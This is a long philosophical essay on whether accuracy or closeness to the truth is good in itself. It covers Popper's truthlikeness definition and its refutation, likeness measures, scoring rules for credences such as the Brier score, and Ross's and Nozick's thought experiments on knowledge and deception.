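# Is closeness to the truth good in itself, and should science and AI aim at it?

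## What it means to treat closeness to the truth as a good in itself

People generally want their beliefs to be true, and philosophers disagree about whether a true belief is worth having only because of what it leads to, or also for its own sake. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true belief about which road goes to Larissa will get to Larissa, so the belief is useful to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* includes the philosopher Christian Piller's example of a useless truth. It concerns the first ten passengers who fly on a certain route to Bydgoszcz with untied shoelaces, within seventeen weeks after their birthdays, and the string formed by the third letters of their family names. A woman who believed the right answer would have a true belief that did nothing for her. The question is whether she would be better off, even slightly,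 for having it.

The accuracy view is the claim that closeness to the truth, in one mind or in a whole world of minds, is good in itself and should be an aim. It combines three claims. The claim about value is that it is good for its own sake that minds represent things as they are. The claim about degree is that being less wrong is better than being more wrong, even where nobody is exactly right. The claim about conduct is that scientists, or the people who build AI systems, should aim for this good.

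A person can accept some of these and reject the rest. Accuracy might be good but too small a good to be worth anyone's effort. Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, doubts that truth has any value of its own, but he allows that people may do well to care about it for its own sake, since the habit brings useful discoveries and possibly a more satisfying life. Michael Lynch argues that such care is part of intellectual integrity, which is part of a flourishing life. His argument gives people a good reason to care about truth in this way, but a weaker reason to think that Piller's string of letters is worth knowing.

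The idea is old. Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by claiming that all people by nature desire to know. His evidence is that they delight in their senses, above all sight, even when they have no plan to act on what they see. In the twentieth century, philosophers drew up lists of things good in themselves. William Frankena's 1973 list, one of the most comprehensive, includes truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, along with pleasure, beauty, friendship and many others. Philosophers later came to prefer short lists, though Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), finds no persuasive rationale for the preference. Whether something appears on a list is no argument for or against its being good in itself, which is why W. D. Ross, G. E. Moore and Robert Nozick turned to thought experiments.

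### Good for its own sake, and how good

A thing has instrumental value if it brings about something else that is valuable, as cash does. It has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as many people think health is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces the first kind of value to the second by repeatedly asking why something is good. If we ask someone why it is good to help people in need, she may say that it is good for their needs to be met, and if we ask why that is good, she may say that it brings them pleasure. Eventually she reaches something she considers good without any further reason, and this is what has final value for her. Monroe Beardsley denied that the chain of reasons has to end, but his is a minority position. Someone who holds the accuracy view thinks it can end with accuracy. A cosmologist who still thinks it good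 to know the rate at which the universe expands, even when she can find no further application for it, treats that knowledge as an end.

Many writers use "intrinsic" where others use "final" to describe the value a thing has for its own sake. Christine Korsgaard pointed out that the two words differ in meaning, since a thing's relations to other things can make it valuable for its own sake. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which is special because of its history, not its ink or nib. Similarly, a belief is true because of how it relates to the world outside the believer's head, so its truth could hardly give it intrinsic value in the strict sense, though it could still give it final value. Hurka uses "intrinsic" loosely enough to include value that depends on relations, and argues that the choice of word makes no substantive difference.

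Truth can also have final value without outweighing everything else, though people confuse the two. Stephen Stich describes a passenger who has a true belief about when his flight leaves, catches the flight, and dies when it crashes. He would have been better off with a false belief. Wrenn, who is not trying to defend the accuracy view, says this shows that truth has finite value and that survival is worth more, not that truth isn't good in itself. Philosophers call a good *pro tanto* if it counts in favour of a thing but other considerations can outweigh it. Someone who hears how a film ends before she sees it gains a true belief but loses an evening's pleasure, and a defender of accuracy can say that the loss outweighs the gain.

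Useless truths are harder for the defender, because nothing outweighs the value of truth in these cases, so that value should be apparent. Jonathan Kvanvig and Lynch both think it is. They argue that people ignore the number of blades of grass on a lawn because time and attention are scarce. For a being with no such limits and no unmet needs, the cognitive ideal would include knowing everything, even the number of blades of grass.

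Wrenn answers that truth is at best the least of all intrinsic goods, and he suspects that it is not one at all. He concedes that a being that believes every truth seems more impressive than one that believes every truth except the pointless ones. But if the extra truths came with a headache, however short, he thinks a person who turned them down would not be undervaluing anything. With other goods, refusing a small sacrifice can be a mistake, as when somebody would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa*. Wrenn attributes the appeal of omniscience to conditioning. True beliefs so often accompany success that people come to like them for themselves, much as they come to like a product that advertisers show beside something pleasant.

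Wrenn admits that his story about conditioning is partly conjecture, and his verdict on the headache is an intuition that Kvanvig could dispute if the headache lasted only a second. The test also applies only to truths that matter to nothing else, and a defender who thinks some truths matter more than others can concede that these have little value, though which truths count, and how much, is a separate problem. Still, Wrenn is right to press the point, because if accuracy has enough final value to guide anyone, there should be some truth with no further use for which a person ought to make some sacrifice.

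### Good by the standards of inquiry, and good overall

A defender needs more than veritism to show that closeness to the truth is good in itself. Veritism, which many epistemologists accept, is the thesis that true or accurate belief is the only fundamental epistemic good, meaning the only one by the standards of belief and inquiry. Pritchard (2021) argues for veritism in *In Defence of Veritism*, but he cautions in his first footnote that even if truth is the fundamental epistemic good, it does not follow that truth is good overall, or "simpliciter".

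The caution rests on a point of grammar from Peter Geach. A red fly is both red and a fly, but a big fly is only big for a fly. "Epistemically valuable" may work like "big fly", so that something can be epistemically valuable without being valuable. Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Veritism and ways of deriving epistemic value*, illustrates the idea with chess. A good move is one that helps to checkmate the opponent, and players can rank moves without asking whether checkmate has any value outside the game. Ernest Sosa makes the same comparison with coffee, since people who detest it can still learn to tell a good cup from a bad one. On this view, epistemologists can assess epistemic value as judges assess coffee, without deciding whether it is worth having.

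Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, argues against this separation. If epistemic value is like value in chess, then someone who agrees that true beliefs have epistemic value but doesn't care at all makes no mistake, and Perrine is sure that such a person does make one. He also argues that a philosopher could describe an "epistemic*" point of view based on some other fundamental good. If epistemic value has no tie to value overall, it is hard to see why the ordinary standards are more important than these invented ones. He concludes that epistemic value has to be a kind of final value.

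The argument has force against philosophers who say that epistemology matters and also that its values are separate from all others. It has less force against a thoroughgoing sceptic, who will deny the premise that the indifferent man is mistaken. Allan Hazlett, one such sceptic, compares the rules of belief to those of a club whose members have agreed not to eat peas with spoons. The comparison is weak in one respect, because club members can leave or vote to change their rules, while a man who announces that he has given up on evidence can still be criticised for ignoring it. People who hold the accuracy view want accuracy to count when someone sets a research budget or designs a machine, so they still need an argument that accuracy is good overall, which veritism alone does not supply.

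### What has the value

"Truth is good" sounds odd when applied to a particular truth. Wrenn's example is that more than a billion people live in absolute poverty. That fact is not good, but it might be good that somebody who considers the matter believes it, given that it is true. Most philosophers therefore attach the value to beliefs and similar attitudes, not to propositions. Jim Hutchinson, one of the contributors Moretti, Hartl and Gyarmathy introduce in *The Value of Truth*, finds fault with all the usual arguments for leaving propositions out.

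We can assess the accuracy of a whole mind as well as that of a single belief, and when we assess a whole mind, omissions count. Someone who suspends judgement about everything has no false beliefs, but no true ones either. Gaining truths and avoiding errors are different goals, so anyone who assesses a mind has to decide how much risk of error a new truth is worth. Moretti and colleagues explain that virtue epistemologists consider the intellectual character of a person or community before any single belief.

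The largest thing whose accuracy might be good in itself is a whole world, meaning all the minds in it. The choice of whose accuracy to count makes a practical difference. A mathematician who proves a theorem and burns the proof has made only her own mind more accurate, but she may do the same for thousands of others if she publishes it. A government that studies its citizens closely and lies to them makes its officials more accurate and the population less so. Someone who cares about the officials' accuracy will judge that government very differently from someone who cares about the whole country's.

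The accuracy view assumes that there is objective truth, meaning what is so whatever anyone believes. Wrenn imagines that he carefully counts the blades of grass in his yard while a prankster steals one behind his back. He has every reason to believe his count, and everyone he tells might believe it too, but it is wrong by one. The accuracy view needs facts like that one, but it doesn't need objective moral facts. A. J. Ayer held that calling something good expresses an attitude and states no fact. Even on his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article makes clear, valuing a thing for itself differs from valuing it for its results, so a follower of Ayer can value accuracy for itself. If she thinks that moral sentences are neither true nor false, she leaves them out of the things to be accurate about. But she can't consistently say that someone indifferent to accuracy has got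 a fact about value wrong.

### How an aim can guide

If accuracy is good overall, there is still more than one way to act on that. A chemistry teacher, for example, could tell her class that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. This is false, but suppose that pupils who start from it go on to learn more chemistry.

The teacher might treat accuracy as a quantity and do whatever yields the most of it. She would then tell the falsehood if it made her pupils' beliefs more accurate over the years. On Pritchard's reading, Alvin Goldman's version of veritism has roughly this form, with true beliefs as the quantity. Or she might treat accuracy as one good and weigh it against others, such as the pupils' confidence and the hours left for the rest of the syllabus. Or she might treat it as a limit on what she may do. She would then never assert what she knows to be false, whatever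 the effect on total accuracy, so she would have to tell the class that the picture is a simplification. Kant's remarks about the dignity of persons also set a limit of this kind, since they concern how to behave towards rational beings, not how much value a world contains. Some epistemologists take the same approach to belief, and hold that people have certain obligations about what to believe regardless of the consequences.

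Each approach has a drawback. A pure maximiser will deceive a few people to improve the beliefs of many, and will give up sleep to work on Piller's letters if nothing better is available. A limit gives nobody a reason to find anything out, since a person can respect it fully by never lying, without learning anything. Weighing fits best with the idea that accuracy is a pro tanto good, but it settles very little until someone specifies the weights.

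Anyone who proposes accuracy as an aim, whether for a theory, a laboratory or a machine, therefore owes an answer to four questions:

1. What counts as closeness to the truth? It might mean few errors, many truths, confidence that matches the facts, or a grasp of how the facts explain one another.
2. Whose accuracy is it: one person's, an institution's, a machine's, or that of everyone whom the proposal affects?
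3. Does the proposer value accuracy for itself or for its effects? It helps to ask whether she would still want it if the benefits went away.
4. What does she weigh it against, and how much of that would she give up?

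## Measuring closeness to the truth: Popper's definition and what replaced it

Anyone who aims at accuracy has to be able to tell, at least sometimes, that one answer is closer to the truth than another. Often this seems easy. The solar system has eight planets, so a person who thinks it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than a person who thinks it has nine billion. Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. They have been trying to define it since the early 1960s, and this has been surprisingly difficult.

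Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth, or truthlikeness, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He believed that scientific theories are almost certainly false, but that scientists still make progress towards the truth. If he was right about both, some false theories must be closer to the truth than others. Popper distinguished truthlikeness from probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains. The claim that it either will or won't rain tomorrow is certain to be true, but it gives no information about the weather. A detailed forecast is much less likely to be exactly right, but it may still be closer to the whole truth about tomorrow's weather.

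### Popper's definition and its refutation

Popper compared theories by what follows from them. If there are nine planets, it follows that there are more than five, which is true, and that there are more than eight, which is false. On his definition, theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if it meets two conditions:

1. Every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A.
2. Every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.

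On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B only if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks. A must also have a true consequence that B lacks, or avoid a false consequence that B has.

The definition works well for true theories. They have no false consequences, so when one true theory implies another and is more informative, it counts as closer to the truth. "There are eight planets" is closer than "there are between seven and nine", which is closer than "there is at least one". But Popper mainly wanted to compare false theories, and in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under his definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

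Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two steps, which can be illustrated with theories about the number of planets. Let A be the theory that there are nine planets and B the theory that there are nine billion. A ought to be closer to the truth than B.

A implies a truth that B doesn't, such as "there are fewer than a hundred planets". A also implies a falsehood, such as "there are more than eight planets". It therefore implies both together, "there are more than eight planets and fewer than a hundred", which is false because its first part is false. B doesn't imply this joint claim, because B doesn't imply that there are fewer than a hundred planets. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and A fails the second condition.

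A can't win by avoiding one of B's errors either. B implies the falsehood that there are more than a hundred planets, and A doesn't. The claim "if there are more than eight planets, there are more than a hundred" is true, because logicians count an if-then claim as true whenever its first part is false. It follows from B, because B implies the second part. But it doesn't follow from A. A implies that there are more than eight planets, so if A also implied the if-then claim, it would imply that there are more than a hundred, which it doesn't. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and A fails the first condition.

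The same constructions work for any two false theories. If one implies a truth that the other doesn't, it also implies a falsehood that the other doesn't. If it avoids one of the other's falsehoods, it also misses one of the other's truths.

Popper replied that nobody needed a precise logical definition of verisimilitude, which Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing. He was partly right, because people use many concepts they can't define. But the natural informal explanation of closeness to the truth, "more truths and fewer errors", also failed for comparing false theories. Tichý and Miller had shown that, if every consequence counts, one false theory never has both more truths and fewer errors than another.

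Popper was also tempted to count only a theory's true consequences. This can rank false theories, but it does so badly. By this measure, someone who believes that there are nine planets gets closer to the truth by adding that all nine are made of green cheese, because the longer theory implies everything the shorter one does and some further truths. Anyone who knew that her theory was false could likewise improve it by adding any other claim.

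### Counting mistakes

Tichý and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen, working separately, asked how much the world would resemble the actual world if a theory were true, instead of listing the theory's consequences.

In Tichý's weather example, suppose the only facts are whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, which makes eight possibilities, and that it is in fact all three. The forecast "not hot, rainy, windy" contains one mistake, "not hot, not rainy, windy" contains two, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" contains three. If we measure distance from the truth by counting mistakes, the first forecast is the closest and the third is the farthest. That order is surely right, but Popper's definition can't produce it.

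Many forecasts are vaguer than these and leave several possibilities open. Tichý, and later Graham Oddie, averaged those possibilities' distances from the truth. "Hot and rainy" allows for wind, at distance 0, and for no wind, at distance 1, so its average is 0.5. "Hot, rainy, not windy" is false and scores 1. The empty claim that it is either windy or not leaves all eight possibilities open, and their average is 1.5. So a false but nearly correct forecast can be closer to the truth than an empty truth, which Popper's definition ruled out.

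Averaging has odd results too. "It is hot or not rainy" and "it is hot or not rainy or windy" are both true, and the first is more informative. But the first has an average distance of 1.5 and the second about 1.43, so the weaker truth counts as closer. Ilkka Niiniluoto, another Finnish philosopher, wanted a stronger truth always to count as closer than a weaker one. He added up the distances of all the open possibilities, which penalises vagueness, and averaged this total with the distance of the nearest possibility. On his measure, "not hot, not rainy" leaves open possibilities at distances 2 and 3. The nearest is 2 and the total is 5, so the score is 3.5. "Not hot, not rainy, not windy" leaves open only the possibility at distance 3, so it scores 3 and counts as closer to the truth, even though it contains an extra error.

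By both averaging and Niiniluoto's measure, someone who aims at accuracy can't be sure of getting closer to the truth just by collecting truths. Suppose a woman believes there are either seven planets or a hundred. She then learns, correctly, that there are more than seven, and concludes that there are a hundred. She reasoned well from true evidence, but she is now much further from the truth by both measures.

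### The choice of vocabulary

Miller raised a more basic objection, which applies to every measure that counts mistakes. He introduced two new weather words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Together with "hot", these two words can describe all eight possibilities. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, so in the new vocabulary it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. We can now translate the three false forecasts into this vocabulary and count their mistakes again.

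| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed. The best forecast has become the worst, although nobody has changed their mind about the weather.

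Logic alone gives no reason to prefer our weather vocabulary to Miller's. We might call "minnesotan" artificial because we define it using "hot" and "rainy", but a native speaker of Miller's language could say the same about our words. She could correctly define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan". The same problem arises in physics. Physicists can state Newton's theory with different sets of basic concepts, and they normally regard the results as the same theory. Their choice of concepts doesn't affect whether the theory is true, but it might affect how close the theory is to the truth.

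Defenders of likeness have two replies. One is that only some properties are natural, so "hot" and "rainy" correspond to real divisions in the world and "minnesotan" does not. On this view, mistakes count only when they concern natural properties. The philosopher David Armstrong thought we would learn from developed science which properties are genuine, and he expected them to be more like mass than like heat or rain.

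Most people would want to give this reply, but it makes distance from the truth hard to estimate. Suppose we know only that it is rainy. In the ordinary vocabulary, "not hot, rainy, windy" must then be closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", because they differ only about the rain. This doesn't follow in Miller's vocabulary, where the second forecast is closer if the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. So until we know which properties are natural, we can't be sure which forecast our evidence favours. The difficulty is smaller if we also have evidence about which properties are natural, for example about which ones take part in causes and effects. We could then give each vocabulary a probability and weight the distances by those probabilities.

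Tichý himself replied differently, by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the first, "hot, rainy, windy" is one step away from "not hot, rainy, windy". In the second, the supposed translations of these claims are three steps apart. If a possibility is partly defined by which others are next to it, the translations are wrong and there is no contradiction. But this reply creates an even bigger problem. Two groups of forecasters could watch the same sky and make what looks like the same prediction, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. Neither group would be counting wrongly, and neither way of counting would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a realist who wants to avoid this has to say that some ways of dividing up the world really are better than others, which means relying on natural properties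 again.

### Scoring degrees of belief

So far each forecaster has made a prediction without saying how confident they are. People are more confident of some things than of others, and philosophers represent this with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A second group of philosophers has tried to measure the accuracy of credences instead of theories. They have had more success in one respect, since they can derive rules of good thinking from their measures.

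They most often use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Its penalty is the square of the difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain. If it rains, her penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If it stays dry, her penalty is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. She gives rain a 70 per cent chance and dry weather 30 per cent, so she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21.

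She might be tempted to exaggerate and announce that rain is certain. Then she pays nothing if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so she expects a penalty of 0.30. Exaggeration makes her expected score worse, and so does false modesty. For a forecaster with credence p who reports r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when she reports exactly what she believes. Philosophers call a score "strictly proper" if, as here, a person expects to score better by reporting her own probabilities than by reporting any others, whatever her probabilities are.

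Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Alvin Goldman, the veritist, and several others have proposed using the gap without squaring it. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, but she expects only 0.30 if she claims to be certain of rain. To minimise her expected inaccuracy on this measure, she would have to become certain of rain without any new evidence.

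In 1998 James Joyce used scores like Brier's to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, a person's credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1. A man with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't breaks this rule, because his credences add up to 1.2, while someone whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4 follows it.

| | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't rain |
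|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second person does better whatever the weather. The first man can therefore know, without checking the weather, that he could be more accurate and which credences would make him so. A pair of credences has this defect exactly when it doesn't add up to 1. If the pair does add up to 1, a rival that was better in every case would also have a better expected score, which a strictly proper score rules out.

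Earlier philosophers had defended the same law by pointing out that someone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose him money. Joyce's argument assumes only that the man wants to be accurate, and it still gives him a reason to change his mind. This is encouraging for the accuracy view because it shows that a concern for accuracy can guide a person without help from anything else he cares about.

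However, the result depends on the choice of score. Oddie points out in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that the plain gap supports no such argument. Under the plain gap, both people's penalties are 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't. For any credences in a claim and its denial, the penalties in the two cases always add up to 2, so nobody can do better in one case without doing worse in the other. Joyce therefore needs a reason to reject the plain gap. The reason can't just be that the Brier score gives the result he wants, and it is not obvious that accuracy alone provides one. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* that if accuracy is the only final good in the realm of belief, it is hard to justify counting only strictly proper scores as legitimate.

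### Near misses and hedged bets

The Brier score also treats someone who is certain that there are nine planets the same as someone who is certain that there are nine billion, because each has put all their confidence in a false answer and none in the true one. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild guess, which is the distinction that prompted the search for truthlikeness.

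Joyce anticipated the complaint, using the example of Copernicus, who thought the earth's orbit was circular, and Kepler, who thought it was an ellipse. Neither was exactly right, but Kepler was closer. Joyce replied that Kepler's false belief led him to many more true ones, for example that the earth's average distance from the sun varies with the season. If we score all their beliefs, and not just the one about the orbit's shape, Kepler should score higher.

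Oddie checked this on a small weather problem with only two features, heat and rain. These give four possibilities, from which fifteen different claims can be built, including "it is hot", "it is hot or rainy" and "it is hot if and only if it is rainy". Suppose it is hot and rainy. A woman who is certain it is hot and not rainy gets eight of the fifteen claims wrong, and so does a man who is certain it is neither. If every claim counts equally, a near miss has no advantage, because for each natural truth the woman gets right, she gets some contrived one wrong. Popper's definition failed for much the same reason.

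Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had suggested giving some claims more weight than others. If only the basic claims count, the woman scores better than the man, because she is right about the heat and wrong about the rain, while he is wrong about both. But the problem returns if a third person hedges, putting half his credence in "hot and not rainy" and half in "not hot and rainy". Each of these possibilities is one mistake from the truth, as hers is. His credence is 0.5 in heat and 0.5 in rain, so his Brier penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while hers is 0 + 1 = 1. His penalty is half hers, though he seems no closer to the truth.

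According to Oddie, no good measure should allow this. If someone spreads his credence over a set of possibilities, a person who is certain of the one nearest the truth should do at least as well. Oddie calls this idea *proximity* and says that every serious account of truthlikeness satisfies it. The unweighted Brier score violates it badly. Someone who divides her credence equally among all three false possibilities, including the one that is wrong about everything, gets an average penalty of just over 0.35, while someone who is certain of one of the two nearest gets 0.53. Oddie proves that every proper score conflicts with proximity under any acceptable choice of weights, provided that penalties have an upper limit and that the total is a weighted sum of the penalties for single claims. The conflict comes from the same feature that discourages exaggeration. A proper score has to penalise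 a credence of one half by less than half the maximum, so it rewards hedging, even between falsehoods.

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, answers that Oddie asks for too much, because a person can care both about near misses and about how evenly someone spreads her confidence over the wrong answers. Schoenfield requires only that closeness count when other things are equal. Suppose again that it is hot and rainy, and that two people both give this a credence of 0.4. One puts 0.5 on "hot and not rainy" and 0.1 on "neither", and the other does the reverse. With weight on the basic claims alone, the score is proper and gives the first person a penalty of 0.37 and the second 0.61, so the person whose mistaken confidence is nearer the truth does better.

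Schoenfield admits the fit is imperfect. Suppose there are three planets, and two people are both 91 per cent sure that there is only one and 3 per cent sure that there are four. The first gives 5 per cent to two planets and 1 per cent to five, and the second gives 1 per cent to two and 5 per cent to five. The first has put more of her confidence near the truth. But if we score both on claims of the form "there are at most so many planets", the first gets a penalty of about 1.75 and the second about 1.68. This is because both are far too confident that there are at most two planets, the first slightly more so, and squaring penalises large errors heavily. In cases like this, the preference for evenness outweighs the preference for closeness.

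Still, there is a good reason to want a single measure. Suppose a woman's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in there being eight planets and 0.1 in there being one, and rules out every other number. If she valued closeness as a separate good, she might be tempted to move the 0.1 from one planet to seven, so that if there are eight, the rest of her confidence would be close to the truth. That would be absurd, since she knows there aren't seven. Under a proper score, she always expects to do best by keeping the credences her evidence supports, so she has no such temptation.

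Schoenfield's defence of evenness is less useful to the accuracy view. She argues that if we don't know what bets a person will face, we should expect that person to lose less when their confidence in falsehoods is spread evenly. With a credence of 0.8 in one falsehood and 0 in another, the expected loss is 0.32, and with 0.4 in each it is 0.16. This is a good reason to want even credences, but a practical one, so someone who thinks accuracy is good for its own sake can't use it to explain why evenness is part of accuracy.

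Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, argues against Oddie that a unified approach to truthlikeness and the accuracy of credences is still possible. Oddie did not show that such an approach must fail if its score isn't a sum of separate penalties, though he thought its prospects poor.

### A complete ranking or only clear cases

Philosophers have not agreed on how to rank all theories by their closeness to the truth, let alone all states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus on which approach to truthlikeness is best, and little prospect of combining the strengths of all of them. How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for.

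Anyone who wants to maximise accuracy faces a serious difficulty, because she has to compare every option with every other and add up gains and losses across many beliefs and people. The totals depend on whether she uses averages or Niiniluoto's measure, squares or plain gaps, and on how she weights the claims. If she instead treats accuracy as one good among several, she doesn't need a complete ranking. She can rely on the cases where the reasonable measures agree, and say that accuracy doesn't settle the others. We already treat health this way. Nobody can say exactly whether a man with a bad back is healthier than a man with poor eyesight, but both are healthier than a man who is dying, and doctors treat patients without ranking them all.

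She may not need a single measure either. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm (2012), in *Getting it Right*, suggest that there are several kinds of accuracy, of which true belief is only the most prominent. If so, a good guess and a well-judged credence might be two ways of getting things right, and it would be less surprising that one formula doesn't fit both. But she would then have to say what to do when the two conflict, as they do badly in the case of the woman who was tempted to believe in seven planets.

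Even clear cases depend on an answer to Miller. Let the "schmanet number" be the number of planets, except that nine and nine billion are swapped. There are eight planets, so the true schmanet number is also eight. Someone who believes there are nine planets believes the schmanet number is nine billion, and someone who believes there are nine billion planets believes it is nine. Measured in schmanets, the second person is closer to the truth. Nobody should measure in schmanets, but a defender of the accuracy view has to be able to explain why, and she could give two main explanations.

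A defender could say that planets are a real feature of the world and schmanets are not. Then the value of accuracy depends on a substantial claim about nature, that some properties are real and others are only combinations of them. Or she could say that people have reasons to care how many planets there are and none to care about schmanets. Schoenfield leans this way when she lets the measure of accuracy vary with the occasion. A host who needs chairs for fifteen guests is nearly right if she expects fourteen. If she is planning a game played in pairs, she would do better to expect thirteen, because then she would at least know that someone will be left without a partner. This answer avoids the claim about nature, but it makes closeness to the truth depend partly on what people want to know. A defender who accepts it can't say that a mind would be equally close to the truth whatever anyone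 cared about.

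## Is knowledge better than happy deception? Ross's two worlds and Nozick's machine

People who agree on which of two minds is closer to the truth can still disagree about whether that mind is better in any way that matters outside epistemology. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross asks readers to compare two universes. People are equally virtuous and equally happy in both, and happiness goes to the virtuous to the same extent, but in one universe people understand nature and its laws far better. Ross thought that universe was obviously the better one.

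Virtue and happiness are the same in both worlds, so the value of the extra understanding can't come from making people more virtuous or happier. Ross concluded that four things are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. He could find nothing else that was good in itself, apart from combinations of these four.

Ross's two worlds bear directly on whether accurate beliefs are good in themselves, but the comparison is hard to imagine correctly. Understanding nature usually leads to vaccines and safer bridges, so the ignorant universe needs a lot of luck to be equally happy, perhaps no diseases and a very mild climate. A reader who forgets this luck may prefer the universe with more knowledge for its medicine.

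The people in Ross's better universe don't only have true beliefs, but also understand how the facts explain one another. We can separate truth from understanding by changing his case. Suppose people in each universe have an elaborate theory of the night sky, and the two theories are equally satisfying and predict eclipses equally well, but only one is true. The universe with the true theory still seems better, but less obviously so than in Ross's version. Some of the appeal of his example therefore comes from understanding and not from truth alone.

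G. E. Moore had taken a more guarded view in *Principia Ethica* (1903), that knowledge has little or no value by itself but is an essential part of the greatest goods and adds enormously to their value. He could say both because he thought that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. For example, if a man delights in a painted backdrop that he takes for a mountain, his delight still has some value. His experience would be worth much more if the mountain were real, even though the belief that a mountain is there would be worth almost nothing on its own.

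Moore could agree with Ross about the two universes. Ross keeps the amount of pleasure the same, but he doesn't say what people take pleasure in. In the first universe some people presumably enjoy understanding the stars, and Moore would count that enjoyment, together with the true beliefs it depends on, as a great good. Moore and Ross differ over knowledge that nobody cares about. Suppose a woman knows the chemical composition of every star and finds it all tedious. Ross's list implies that her knowledge makes the universe better, while Moore would say it hardly does.

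Moore's verdict on the bored woman is easier to believe. It also preserves part of the accuracy view, because truth is a part of these larger goods rather than a means to them. But on his view, accuracy adds little value to a world unless someone in it cares about the things they are right about.

### The machine and the deceived life

Robert Nozick's experience machine is much more famous than Ross's universes. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines that neuropsychologists can give a person any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and she wouldn't know she was in the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. If they are right to refuse, hedonism about well-being is false, because it holds that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better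 or worse for her.

Nozick gives three reasons for staying out of the machine. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. None of these is simply a wish for true beliefs. If the machine let its users remember where they were, they would no longer believe they had written novels, but they still wouldn't have written any. Most of Nozick's objections would therefore apply to this version of the machine too.

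Nozick's second example, from 1989, bears more directly on accuracy. A man is proud of his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His wife seems faithful but has secret affairs, and his children seem to love him but detest him. He never finds out, and he is happy all his life. Nozick says that few of us would want such a life for our children.

Few would, but the example can't show that the fault lies in the man's false beliefs. If we told him everything, his beliefs would be more accurate, but he would be miserable and still unloved. We could instead leave his beliefs alone and make them true by supposing that his family does love him. His life would be much better, but perhaps because he is loved and not because he is right about it. If we hold a person's beliefs fixed, we can change their accuracy only by changing the world, and that change may be what matters.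 Ross's comparison avoids this problem, since the laws of nature can be the same in both universes while people's grasp of them differs.

Nozick concluded that a connection with reality is valuable in itself, and that this connection is different from merely having true beliefs. He had argued elsewhere that knowledge involves tracking the facts: roughly, a person's belief would have been different if the facts had been. If a man believes his wife is faithful because a fortune-teller said so, and she happens to be, his belief is true but lacks this connection. Someone who values only accuracy has to count his belief as no worse than that of a man who knows his wife well.

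Another difference is that Nozick asks which life is best for the person who lives it, while Ross asks which universe is better. Imagine a man who is dying in hospital, and whose daughter drowned that morning. His nurse knows but says nothing, and he dies content. Many people would say that her silence was better for him. They could consistently add that his dying with a false belief about his daughter was bad in some way, though not bad for him. Similarly, a hedonist about well-being can accept everything Ross says about the two universes, as long as she doesn't also think that only well-being makes a universe good.

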